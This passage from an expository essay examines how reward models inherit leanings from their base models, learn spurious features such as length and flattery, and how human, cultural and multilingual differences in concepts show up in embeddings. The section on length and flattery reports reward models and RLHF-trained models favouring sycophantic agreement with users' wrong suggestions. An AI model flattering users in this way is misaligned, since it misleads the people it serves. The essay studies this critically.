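where p is the probability under Gemma and q the probability under Llama. A token that goes from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.44. One that goes from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million has become 10,000 times more probable, but its score is practically zero.

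By this measure, "Freedom" came first among the 85,517 tokens and "Love" came second to last, above a formatting mark. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21, and the gap generally grew with model size, so a larger base model is unlikely to remove the difference.

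### How much preference data it takes

Public reward models differ in more than their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next few, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

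The gap shrank as the training subsets from a second dataset grew from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, and the source of the data made little difference. The researchers estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma, but this doesn't seem to be a general threshold. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Some public reward models still differed strikingly by base model after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text and may also preserve its leanings.

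This doesn't necessarily show that a base model's leanings override human judgment. The runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen, and training all the weights might overwrite more of those leanings. Also, few of the comparisons may have been relevant to love or freedom, since most people who rate chatbot responses are looking at recipes, code and homework help. Training leaves the base model's leanings in place on topics the comparisons don't cover. Counting the comparisons that require a choice between agency and communion would show which explanation is right, but Christian and colleagues don't report a count.

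### Word probabilities and distances between concepts

One-word answers test reward models only indirectly, because developers use these models to score whole responses. Christian and colleagues point out that the 2025 work also included a search for high-scoring answers of several tokens, which found similar patterns. But an algorithm built those answers to maximise the score, so they may not resemble anything a person or a chatbot would write.

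The evidence from ordinary responses is weaker. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that a reward model ranks text written by its own base model, or by that model's close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do, regardless of its training data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how typical each response was of a particular language model compared with others. Across five reward models, the correlation between this measure and the reward score averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Both results may reflect style more than values.

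Christian and colleagues' results do not by themselves show that a reward model inherits its base model's distances between concepts. The reward models they tested are what Razin and colleagues call explicit reward models, which have a separate scoring layer. The probability of "Love" as an answer depends on the vector for the question alone, while the reward depends on the vector for the question and "Love" together. Gemma could therefore make "Love" very probable and still place the second vector anywhere.

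The scoring layer of an explicit reward model is normally new, so anything the model inherits must come through the base model's vectors and the way training changes them. It may inherit distances between concepts. In Gemma, for example, the vector for "Love" may lie closer to the vectors of responses that raters liked. Another possibility is that the vectors also encode how predictable a word was. If raters tend to prefer fluent, predictable text, the reward model learns to reward predictability, and "Love" scores well in Gemma because Gemma gave it a high probability. This would also fit the 2025 finding that reward models overvalue frequent tokens.

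The formula for how one rating spreads could be used to test the two explanations. For each base model, one could take the inner product of the vector for "Love" with the difference between the preferred and rejected responses in each pair, add up the results, and do the same for "Freedom". If the sums predicted the winning word even after removing any direction that tracks expectedness, inherited distances would be the better explanation. Nobody seems to have done this, and Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work. The evidence so far shows that leanings carry over from base models to reward models, which fits both explanations.

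### How length and flattery enter the score

A reward model also learns spurious features from its preference data because, like the other features it learns, they help predict the raters' choices. Suppose the preferred response is the more correct one in 80% of comparisons and the longer one in 70%, that every difference is one unit, and that the two properties are otherwise unrelated. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry weights are then ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for correctness and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for length. A response that is one unit less correct but two units longer scores 0.31 higher. No comparison included a difference of two units, but a model trained on this reward with reinforcement learning can produce one by writing longer responses.

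The weight of 0.85 is not a mistake as far as the data are concerned. It is the correct weight for predicting these raters.

Flattery also sways reward models. Fein and colleagues took factual questions for which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. With the suggestion added, the five reward models favoured agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares the average scores of 64 responses that agree with the user and 64 that correct the user for each prompt, so its test depends less on any one phrasing.

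Reward models' preference for long answers has partly reversed. Fein and colleagues gave reward models correct solutions to school mathematics problems in a concise version of about 170 words and a wordy one of about 480. An older model preferred the wordy solutions. Several newer models, trained on data that their developers had curated to remove the preference for length, scored wordy solutions so low that they more often ranked a correct solution below a shorter wrong one.

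The 2025 token search found that reward models gave low scores to words for groups of people, including "Jews" and "homosexuals". The researchers suspect harmlessness training is responsible. Such words presumably appear often in hateful responses that raters rejected, so the models learned to penalise the words as well as the hateful content.

### Three corrections

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split each response's vector into a "causal" part, which determines the score, and a "non-causal" part, meant to absorb features such as length. During training, a second scoring layer tries to predict the raters' choices from the non-causal part, and the rest of the network is trained to make those predictions fail. To test the method, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and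 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, then to both kinds equally often in the test data. Compared with clean training and test data, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 59.2%, while theirs fell from 72.3% to 70.6%.

The stated reasoning doesn't quite explain this impressive result. The raters' choices are the only supervision in training, and in the altered data the prefix predicted those choices. Removing everything predictive from the non-causal part should therefore push the prefix *into* the causal part. The robustness may come instead from a separate penalty on how much information the causal part can carry. Yang and colleagues consider it an advantage that nobody has to list the spurious features in advance. But people still chose to test the prefix and length, and a feature nobody thought to test could remain in the causal part unnoticed.

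In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) ask the developer for a label that marks the spurious feature, such as whether a response opens with "Yes, you are right." Their method infers hidden factors behind the text, separates those that vary with the label from those that are independent of it, and trains the reward model on the independent ones. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this recovers the independent factors as a group. In the test with the agreeing phrase, worst-case accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. In a second test, all the positive shoe reviews in the training data discussed colour and all the negative ones discussed size. Worst-case accuracy there improved from 31% to 60%.

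Independence is a blunt criterion. If thorough answers tend to be longer, thoroughness isn't independent of length, and the method discards it too.

Ng and colleagues also prove a result for a version of the method that needs no label and keeps only the factors that several raters all rely on. This works only if every rater cares about every genuine factor and no spurious factor influences all of them. If every rater favors long answers, the method treats length as genuine. It can also discard genuine factors. In their illustration, one rater relies on factors 1 to 4 and another on factors 3 to 5, so only factors 3 and 4 remain. If factor 5 is a value that only the second rater's community holds, the method discards it as if it were spurious. Their experiments test only the version with a label.

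Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, adjust a trained reward model instead of changing its training. Using 500 examples, they find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then fix those neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values whenever the model scores a response.

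The table gives the accuracy of one of their two reward models on benchmark pairs, compared with simply subtracting points for length.

| Version | Preferred response is longer | Preferred response is shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| Points off for length | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| Adjusted neurons | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |

Adjusting the neurons does no harm here but has little effect. It looks better in later training. When Shinoda and colleagues used the other reward model to choose training data for a Llama chatbot, the adjustment raised the chatbot's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 47.5% to 50.1%, while the length penalty lowered it to 40.2%. However, the judge was a language model, and such judges often rate longer answers higher. The length penalty did best on a version of the score that corrects for length.

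### Who decides that a feature is spurious

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length. As they raised the penalty, the model's average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. A likely reason is that the model shortened its responses by dropping hedges.

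Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the test includes the true value of every response. Telling them apart requires training a model against the corrected reward and seeing how its behaviour changes, including in features the correction didn't target. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had worked.

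Even that check needs a list of spurious features. In their scheme, a shift towards more confident wording counts as a new bias only if confidence is on the list. Preference data can't fully supply the list, because they show which properties went with the raters' choices, not which ones should have. Lamparth and colleagues likewise note that choosing to remove a feature means declaring it spurious.

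Such a declaration is a judgment about similarity, namely that two responses that differ only in this feature deserve the same score. The designers in the fairness research made the same kind of judgment when they declared that all baby names should count as alike. Fairness researchers argue at length about who may make such judgments, but reward model researchers usually make them in a sentence of the method description.

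Fein and colleagues say, more openly than most, that a reward model that can do the task should rank a plain correct answer first, then a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure", then a wrong answer with the same hedge, and a plain wrong answer last. This ranking is hard to dispute for trivia. But a patient who asks whether a lump is dangerous may well want the hedge, even if the guess turns out to be right.

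Tone is even harder to judge. Shinoda and colleagues count the exclamation mark in "Sure!" as a bias, and Yang and colleagues call their prefix sycophantic phrasing. A programmer who wants a bug fixed would probably be glad to lose both. But for a child learning to read with a chatbot, or someone who has just described a death in the family, a warm tone is a large part of what makes a response better. Fixing neurons at their median weakens the reward model's response to the feature in all these conversations.

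Researchers could settle part of this by holding the content of a response fixed, varying only the politeness, and asking people in each situation which version they prefer. If people still prefer the polite version, politeness isn't spurious for them.

Flattery would pass the same experiment, because people like being flattered. Flattery is also hard to remove without removing something useful. When Fein and colleagues deleted the direction in the vectors that best tracked agreement with the user, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or making some other sacrifice. "Great question, and you're right" may be polite, flattering or simply true. A rater who picks the flattering response may later regret it, but the preference data include only the first choice.

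## Whose concepts language models reproduce: individuals, cultures and languages

Reward models take many of their associations from a base model, which learned them from text that millions of people wrote. It matters whose text that was, because people differ a good deal in how they group things, even animals, and one model with one set of embeddings has to serve them all.

### How much people differ

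In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 people in the United States for triplet judgments about ten animals or ten American politicians. Each person had one target, such as a finch, and saw 36 pairs of the other nine items. They decided, for example, whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Every question appeared twice, and people repeated their first answer 88% of the time, so few of them were guessing.

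The researchers then sorted the people who had judged the same target into groups with similar answers. Their method added a group only if this made the answers predictable enough to justify the extra complexity. It also allowed for members of a group to differ about as often as one person's two answers to the same question did, so careless answers alone shouldn't create new groups. With up to 100 people per target, the method found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 versions of each politician. Two random people had the same version of an animal 14% to 70% of the time, depending on the animal, and of a politician only 13% to 33% of the time.

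A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, gave similar numbers. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful.

Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50%, and conclude that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. That conclusion is doubtful, because the 50% is probably a stricter measure than the share of matching answers. The figure for some words is as low as 33%, but with two options and about 90 people per word, the share of matching answers can't average much below 50% even if opinion splits evenly on every question. If the measure corrects for matches by chance, for example, an average of 50% means that people's answers matched about 75% of the time. The grouping doesn't rely on this figure.

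Participants were mostly unaware of the differences. They expected about two thirds of people to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did, even on answers hardly anyone else gave. A developer who trusts their own sense of which requests are alike could easily make the same mistake.

Some disagreement may come from unclear cases rather than different concepts. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, tried to separate the two using cartoon faces. They had 253 people adjust features such as the eyebrows and mouth to make faces look happy, sad or ambiguous, and 684 others rate the emotions in those faces. The raters disagreed more about whether ambiguous faces were positive or negative. But their ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for clearly happy faces than for ambiguous ones. Removing the unclear cases therefore wouldn't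 remove the disagreement.

An average of many people's similarity judgments may therefore match nobody's. Suppose three people answer three triplet questions, and each gives an unusual answer to a different one. The majority gives the usual answer to all three questions, so each person disagrees with the majority once. A kernel based on the majority's answers would generalize each person's judgments incorrectly in some cases. The human kernel in the experiment on fifty actions was an average of many people's judgments.

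### Variety in models and preference training

A language model could in principle reproduce this variety, since it learned from people who disagree. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested five pairs of open models, each with 7 billion parameters. In four pairs, only one model had gone through preference training. In the fifth, one model had gone through an extra round of it. To simulate a population, the researchers put different introductions before the same triplet questions. Some introductions told the model to answer as a person of a particular race, gender, home town, age and job. Others were unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, some with their words scrambled. In further runs, they made the model's choice of words more random.

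Marti and colleagues' grouping method, when applied to the models' answers, mostly gave a very low probability that a word had more than one concept. A few models without preference training reached the human level, but most fell well short. Preference training lowered the probability by about 0.08 on average, though the Gemma pair was an exception. In a second test, on the colours people associate with 199 words, no model's answers were as varied as the human answers, and preference training again generally reduced the variety.

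The human baseline in the triplet test is uncertain. Murthy and colleagues put the probability of more than one concept per word at 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians, and attribute both numbers to the earlier human data. But Marti and colleagues put the probability of a single concept near zero for every word, which would make both numbers close to 1. The numbers may instead be the probability that two random people have different versions of a concept, which they would fit. If so, the models fall even further short of people than the comparison suggests. The comparison between models with and without preference training doesn't depend on the human numbers.

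The simulated participants disagreed with one another at least as often as real people do, but their disagreement had little structure. When a person thinks of penguins mainly as swimmers, that view shapes their answers to many questions, whereas the simulated participants' unusual answers looked more like noise. Unrelated and scrambled sentences increased the variety of answers more than descriptions of people did. These results are discouraging for attempts to recover a group's concepts by telling a model to answer as one of its members.

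The formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback suggests one way preference training could reduce variety. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and the reward model scores the first answer one point higher. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises the first answer's share to 80%. This can happen even if raters don't object to the minority's concept, as long as the common answer scores slightly higher, perhaps because it sounds more familiar.

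It is unclear from these tests whether training on *human* preferences has this effect. In four of the five pairs, another AI system generated the preferences. The fifth pair used human preferences, but it was excluded from the comparison because its base model gave too many unusable answers.

The models are also old and small. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide a hint about larger ones in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*. They asked ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, how often it would ideally like to have various feelings if it were a person. With English prompts, its average score for calm, pleasant feelings was the maximum of 5 in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to preference training, which they think makes the assistant relentlessly positive. But they didn't test a version of the model without that training, and 100 runs of one model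 can't be treated as a sample of 100 people.

All these tests measure only a model's answers. Its vectors could still encode several ways of grouping animals even if its answers nearly always follow one.

### Seagull, sky and dog

Psychologists who compare cultures often ask people which two of three things go together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. People who pair the seagull with the dog are grouping by category, since both are animals, while people who pair it with the sky are grouping by relation, since seagulls fly there. In earlier human studies, East Asians paired by relation more often than Americans did. Neither answer is wrong, but a model that grouped by category might extend a lesson about arson to vandalism, while one that grouped by relation might extend it to firefighting.

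Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 paired items by relation 87% and 85% of the time. Both rates were higher than the average in most Chinese provinces, although models trained largely on English text might be expected to pair like Americans, who pair by relation less often. The score was based on only ten questions, and both models are now old.

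Hu and colleagues gave a similar task to GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, running each model 100 times in Chinese and 100 times in English. A higher score means the model paired items by relation more often. GPT-4o, the American model, averaged 8.10, and ERNIE, the Chinese model, averaged 6.04. The language of the prompt seemed to make no difference, with averages of 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English.

But language has a large effect that the averages don't show. Hu and colleagues report ERNIE's score in each language, and because all four groups of runs were the same size, we can calculate GPT-4o's scores from ERNIE's scores and the averages.

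| Model | Chinese prompts | English prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 | 8.10 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 | 6.04 |
| Average | 7.10 | 7.04 | |

GPT-4o paired by relation more in Chinese than in English, as the human findings would suggest. ERNIE paired by relation more in English, by nearly as much, and the two shifts cancelled out.

Hu and colleagues suggest that prompt language had no overall effect because the relations between these concepts are probably stable in the models' multilingual embedding space. They didn't measure any embeddings, so this is a conjecture. The separate scores are evidence against it, because stable relations alone wouldn't explain shifts of about 1.5 points in opposite directions.

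### Whether the language of the prompt matters

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, reported a more consistent effect of language. GPT's answers in Chinese put more weight on relationships with others and on context than its answers in English, which put more weight on independence and on analysing things separately. ERNIE showed the same tendencies.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, object that this work used only two models and 4 to 12 items per task. They ran similar tests with 30 to 60 items on eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and found no overall effect of prompt language. Some models did shift on particular tasks, including GPT on two.

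Their test may have been biased against the hypothesis. The original items were not public, so they wrote new ones. They also required a reason for every answer, which may have changed the answers. In the experiment on how people explain behaviour, they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages, which could easily have removed the difference they were looking for. Hu and colleagues' data also show that an average over models can hide large shifts in opposite directions.

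None of the seven original tasks involved choosing which two things go together, so the dispute is more about attitudes and styles of reasoning than about similarity between concepts. On the task that does concern similarity, the answers of both GPT-4o and ERNIE seem to depend on the language used, but a developer couldn't have predicted the direction of the effect from the culture of that language's speakers.

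Some apparent effects of culture may come from grammar. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models describe images more holistically in Japanese than in English, with more attention to the whole scene. But merely translating the descriptions shifted the balance between holistic and analytic ones by 13% on average, apparently in part because of word order.

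Political content in the training text can also make answers differ by language. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Fortune*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, and that AI training data included Chinese state-controlled media. Such answers could differ even if the model grouped concepts identically in both languages.

### Differences in the embeddings themselves

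Names can have a large effect on embeddings. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) compares a story in which Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it with two others. One is a reworded version about Jelani, and in the other Alejandro tracks the bird and eats it. In 13 of 14 embedding models, the story in which Alejandro eats the bird was closer to the original than the reworded version was. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, for example, gave it a cosine similarity to the original of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the version about Jelani.

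This example changes the wording along with the name, so we can't tell from it how much the name matters. In a cleaner test, researchers swapped only the names of people and countries in film plots. Two versions of the same plot had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the model, where 1 would mean the names made no difference. Some of the drop is reasonable, since a story set in France isn't quite the same as one set in Belgium. But names still mattered even when the researchers changed only people's names and took all of them from one country. The effect is therefore not in itself a preference for Western names, though it could put people with unfamiliar names at a disadvantage if a system compares them with a pool in which such names are rare.

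Who writes the text also affects the geometry. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, trained separate word embeddings on English tweets from 99 countries and 51 regions of the United States, and measured whether groups of words lay closer to words for women or to words for men. In countries where words about government lay closer to words for women, women tended to have more political power, and this association explained 28% of the variation between countries. Across American states, the position of words about threats explained 51% of the variation in the pay gap between men and women. Randomly chosen words explained at most 9% in either comparison.

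The tweets date from 2018, and the method, word2vec, is older. Friedman and colleagues also tested many combinations of words and statistics, so some of the strongest results may be partly luck. Still, the work is a good illustration of what a shared model might lose. It used 122 million tweets from the United Kingdom and 98,000 from Mauritius, a ratio of more than 1,200 to one. Training one model on all of them would have mostly erased the differences between the two countries' embeddings in favour of the British version.

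A model that covers many languages may still arrange the same concepts differently in each. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, embedded the words for 196 basic concepts in 81 languages with two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R-large. They ranked all pairs of concepts by cosine similarity within each language, then compared the rankings of every two languages. The average Spearman correlation was about 0.09 in one model and 0.07 in the other. These correlations are above chance, but so low that concepts that are close together in one language often aren't in another.

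Agreement was lowest for words about nature and movement, at 0.08 and 0.02, and higher for what the researchers call sociocultural words, at 0.13 and 0.08. People who think the world determines similarity would presumably expect the opposite, because fish and rivers are much the same everywhere. But the sociocultural words are for things like colours, numerals, tools and time, so the higher agreement doesn't show that languages agree about morality or politics.

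These results fit poorly with Hu and colleagues' conjecture of a stable multilingual space, but they don't refute it. Both encoders are several years old, and the researchers gave them single words without context. They had to drop Javanese because more than half of its vectors were identical to others, which suggests that the models represent some languages badly. Comparing the two models on the same language would help show how much of the disagreement is noise. Related languages agreed more, but their shared spellings alone could produce similar vectors.

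Hu and colleagues cite contrary evidence from interpretability studies, in which newer language models handled concepts from different languages in a largely shared space centred on English. No one in this debate has yet compared how a model arranges concepts in each language with the judgments of people who speak it, although Wang, Qin and Liu predict that people, too, will agree more on the sociocultural words.

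### Is there a Western default?

Image generators tend to produce American-looking pictures if the prompt mentions no country. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) describes a test of five open image models on subjects such as houses, food and weddings in China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. The researchers embedded the pictures with CLIP, clustered the embeddings, and compared how the pictures for each country, and those from prompts that named no country, were spread across the clusters. The pictures from prompts without a country were closest to the American ones, with a similarity of 0.892. The next closest pairs were China and Korea (0.888) and Kenya and Nigeria (0.864).

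This test relies on CLIP, an embedding model trained on captioned images from the web. If CLIP distinguishes American scenes poorly from generic ones, it will place them together whatever the generators draw. In another experiment in the same work, the researchers asked image models to edit pictures five times in a row to fit a particular country, and reviewers from that country rated the results. The reviewers' ratings fell sharply, but CLIP's score for how well each picture matched the prompt stayed level or rose slightly. CLIP's scores evidently don't reflect some cultural details that people notice.

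The pictures support the result. For subjects such as a chef or a farmer, the American versions look almost the same as those with no country specified. But the default may not be specifically American, because the test included no European country, and the American and unspecified pictures also looked more modern than most of the others. Pictures of Germany or Australia might have been just as close to the unspecified ones.

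The evidence on how models group concepts fits a Western default much less well. GPT-4o paired concepts by relation more than ERNIE did, and the older GPT models did so more than most Chinese people. Hu and colleagues' other tasks show no consistent pattern. The American image model drew more objects in landscapes than the Chinese one did, a trait psychologists associate with East Asian art, but the Chinese model mentioned more objects when describing pictures. "Western" may also be too broad a label, since reward models built on Llama and Gemma, both from American companies, score freedom and love differently.

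So the evidence that models default to the West is fairly good for what they depict when a prompt doesn't specify a country, but weak for which concepts they treat as similar. This doesn't mean that models group concepts as people outside the West do, because a model could score high on pairing by relation just by learning which words occur together, and its resemblance to East Asian judgments would then be a coincidence.

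Models may represent languages with little text online too coarsely to reproduce anyone's concepts well. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026) compared 30 languages in nine open models. Languages with less text tended to have a higher average cosine similarity between their tokens in the final layer. The rank correlation between the amount of text and this similarity ranged from −0.25 in the largest Gemma model to −0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B.

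They measured single tokens, but if whole responses crowd together in the same way, a reward model would learn less from ratings in those languages. In the worked example of a single comparison, the preferred and rejected responses had the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one training step opened a gap of 1 point between their scores. With embeddings of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the same step would have opened a gap of only 0.04 points. A Yoruba speaker's judgment could then have one twenty-fifth of the effect of the same judgment by an English speaker.

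The amount of text may not be the only cause of the crowding, because the two groups of languages also differ in structure and in how models split their words into tokens. The languages with plenty of text were all European or Turkish, and the rest were all spoken in Africa. Amharic, which has its own script, didn't fit the trend.

Meyer and Buys also tried to correct the geometry by training the models further on ten African languages, with a penalty for high cosine similarity between tokens. The penalty spread the tokens out, but compared with the same training without it, average scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge changed by between −0.2 and +0.4 percentage points. Spreading the vectors apart seems to do little for a language if the model has too little text to learn which words belong together.

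## Inspecting and contesting a learned similarity

How much an outsider can find out about a learned similarity depends largely on their access. A participant in a public consultation who suspects that the software grouped their comment with the wrong ones can usually see only the published summary. The organisers can see more, and the company that trained the embedding model can see more still.

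| What the outsider can get | What they can do with it |
|---|---|
| Outcomes, such as groups or refusals | Change one thing in a text and see whether the outcome changes |
| Similarity scores for items of their choice | Test for suspect associations, examine neighbours, compare the model with people |
| Embeddings of a great many texts | Split scores into features |
| The model's weights | Trace a score back to individual words, or compute how training on one item would affect another |

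An outsider with enough similarity scores hardly needs the embedding vectors, because the cosines between all pairs of items determine the arrangement of their directions, apart from rotation. The exhaustive token search that found "Love" and "Freedom" at the top of reward models' rankings also needed only the models' scores.

### Lessons from word embeddings

Researchers have been inspecting word embeddings for social bias for about ten years. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, introduced the word embedding association test, modelled on a psychological test of how quickly people pair words. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a single word w is

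s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B),

and the effect size is

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

Suppose A contains male words and B female ones. The words in X, "programmer" and "engineer", have associations of 0.3 and 0.1, and those in Y, "nurse" and "librarian", have −0.1 and −0.3. The averages are 0.2 and −0.2, and dividing their difference by the standard deviation of 0.22 gives a d of 1.8, close to its maximum of 2. To see how easily chance could produce this, the test reassigns the target words to X and Y in every possible way. With four words, one of only six possible assignments gives a difference this large, so real tests need longer lists.

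In an embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words (effect size 1.50). European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were (1.41), and men's names were closer to career words than women's names were (1.81). Across 50 occupations, association with female words correlated with the share of women in the occupation at 0.90. An accurate record of the job market and a prejudice about it can therefore look the same in this kind of test. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue that a prejudice differs from other regularities in language only in its harmful consequences.

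The effect size d is easy to misread because it divides by the spread of the associations. It would still be 1.8 if all four associations in the example were ten times smaller. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias. The test also detects only biases that someone thought to look for. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) points out that an expert based in the United States may not think to test for caste, so a bias against certain Indian surnames could go unnoticed. It proposes generating the tests automatically instead.

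Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried to remove gender bias from word embeddings. They took the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he" and found the main direction these differences share. If g is that direction, with length 1, the correction replaces each gender-neutral word's vector w by

w′ = w − ⟨w, g⟩g,

which leaves words such as "queen" and "brother" alone. A further step places every neutral word equally close to both members of each gendered pair. "Nurse" is then no closer to "she" than to "he".

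This treatment removes much less gender bias than it seems to. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender association before debiasing and used an algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original associations of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original association of another 4,000 with 89% accuracy. For a second method, which trains vectors to confine gender to one coordinate, the two figures were 86% and 97%.

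Removing one direction leaves most similarities between words as they were. In a toy space whose first coordinate is the gender direction, "nurse" might be at (3, 4, 0), "receptionist" at (3, 4, 1) and "captain" at (−3, 0, 4). Setting the first coordinate to 0 leaves a cosine of 0.97 between "nurse" and "receptionist" and 0 between "nurse" and "captain". Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program that screens résumés could learn from a few stereotyped words to prefer male candidates and extend the preference to those words' neighbours, without ever using "he" or "she". Similarly, a name's neighbours might still reveal race even though Mukherjee and colleagues reported smaller effect sizes after removing 50 directions.

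Some of the remaining similarity may not be bias. Nurses and caregivers both look after people, so "nurse" and "caregiver" should probably be close. Bolukbasi and colleagues called associations like the one between "receptionist" and "softball" indirect bias, and estimated that gender accounted for 67% of how strongly "receptionist" leaned towards "softball" rather than "football". But they also noted that "mathematician" and "geometry" are close for good reasons, although both lean male. To decide how much of the remaining similarity to remove, someone must first decide which reasons are good.

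A recent test of debiasing has much the same limitation. In *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) combined words for gender and race and removed directions for warmth and competence, two dimensions that psychologists use to describe stereotypes. They then compared how the combined identities ranked by similarity to words such as "friendly" and "cold" before and after. The rank correlation was about 0.998 or higher in every setup, which they take to mean that the embeddings kept their structure. However, one would also expect the rankings to barely change if the stereotypes had survived. Kocadag and colleagues cite Gonen and Goldberg but didn't repeat their tests, so the results show that debiasing did little damage to the embeddings but don't show whether it removed the stereotypes.

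### Why two texts score as similar

*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that explain individual similarity scores. Attribution methods divide a score among pairs of words, one from each text, rather than among single words as ordinary attribution does, because a word affects similarity only in relation to the other text. One method moves from an uninformative reference input to the real one in small steps and adds up how much each pair contributes along the way. In an example with 50 steps, the total of the contributions differed from the score of 0.618 by 0.001.

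This kind of attribution requires the model's weights, and the computation grows with the size of the embedding. An embedding of 1,000 numbers takes 2,000 gradient calculations per pair of texts. The version whose contributions add up exactly to the score also requires fine-tuning the model first, so an auditor would be explaining a slightly different model from the one in use. A simpler approach, which takes less computation, matches each word's vector in one text with its closest counterpart in the other. The matches are easy to read but can mislead, because by the last layer a word's vector also encodes much of the sentence around it.

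Developers can also build embeddings with named dimensions. In one design, a language model answers a list of yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it is about sports, and the answers become its coordinates. In another, separate blocks of the embedding cover aspects such as negation and number. This design gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76 and shows that the shared concepts raise the score while the different numbers lower it. Embeddings made from questions don't yet seem to perform as well as ordinary ones, probably because questions that suit every text are hard to find. But a consultation on a single topic needs far fewer questions, and the participants could write them.

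Sparse autoencoders, which express a vector as a combination of features, can be applied to embeddings that already exist. If two embeddings are approximately Σ aᵢdᵢ and Σ bⱼdⱼ, where the d's are feature directions of length 1, then their inner product is approximately

Σ aᵢbⱼ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩,

summed over every pair of features. Take two invented comments, "The congestion charge will clean the air, so bring it in" and "The congestion charge won't clean the air, so drop it". Suppose their embeddings have length 1 and a cosine of 0.85, the directions for support and opposition have a cosine of −0.5, and all the other directions are perpendicular.

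| Part of the score | Strength in first comment | Strength in second comment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
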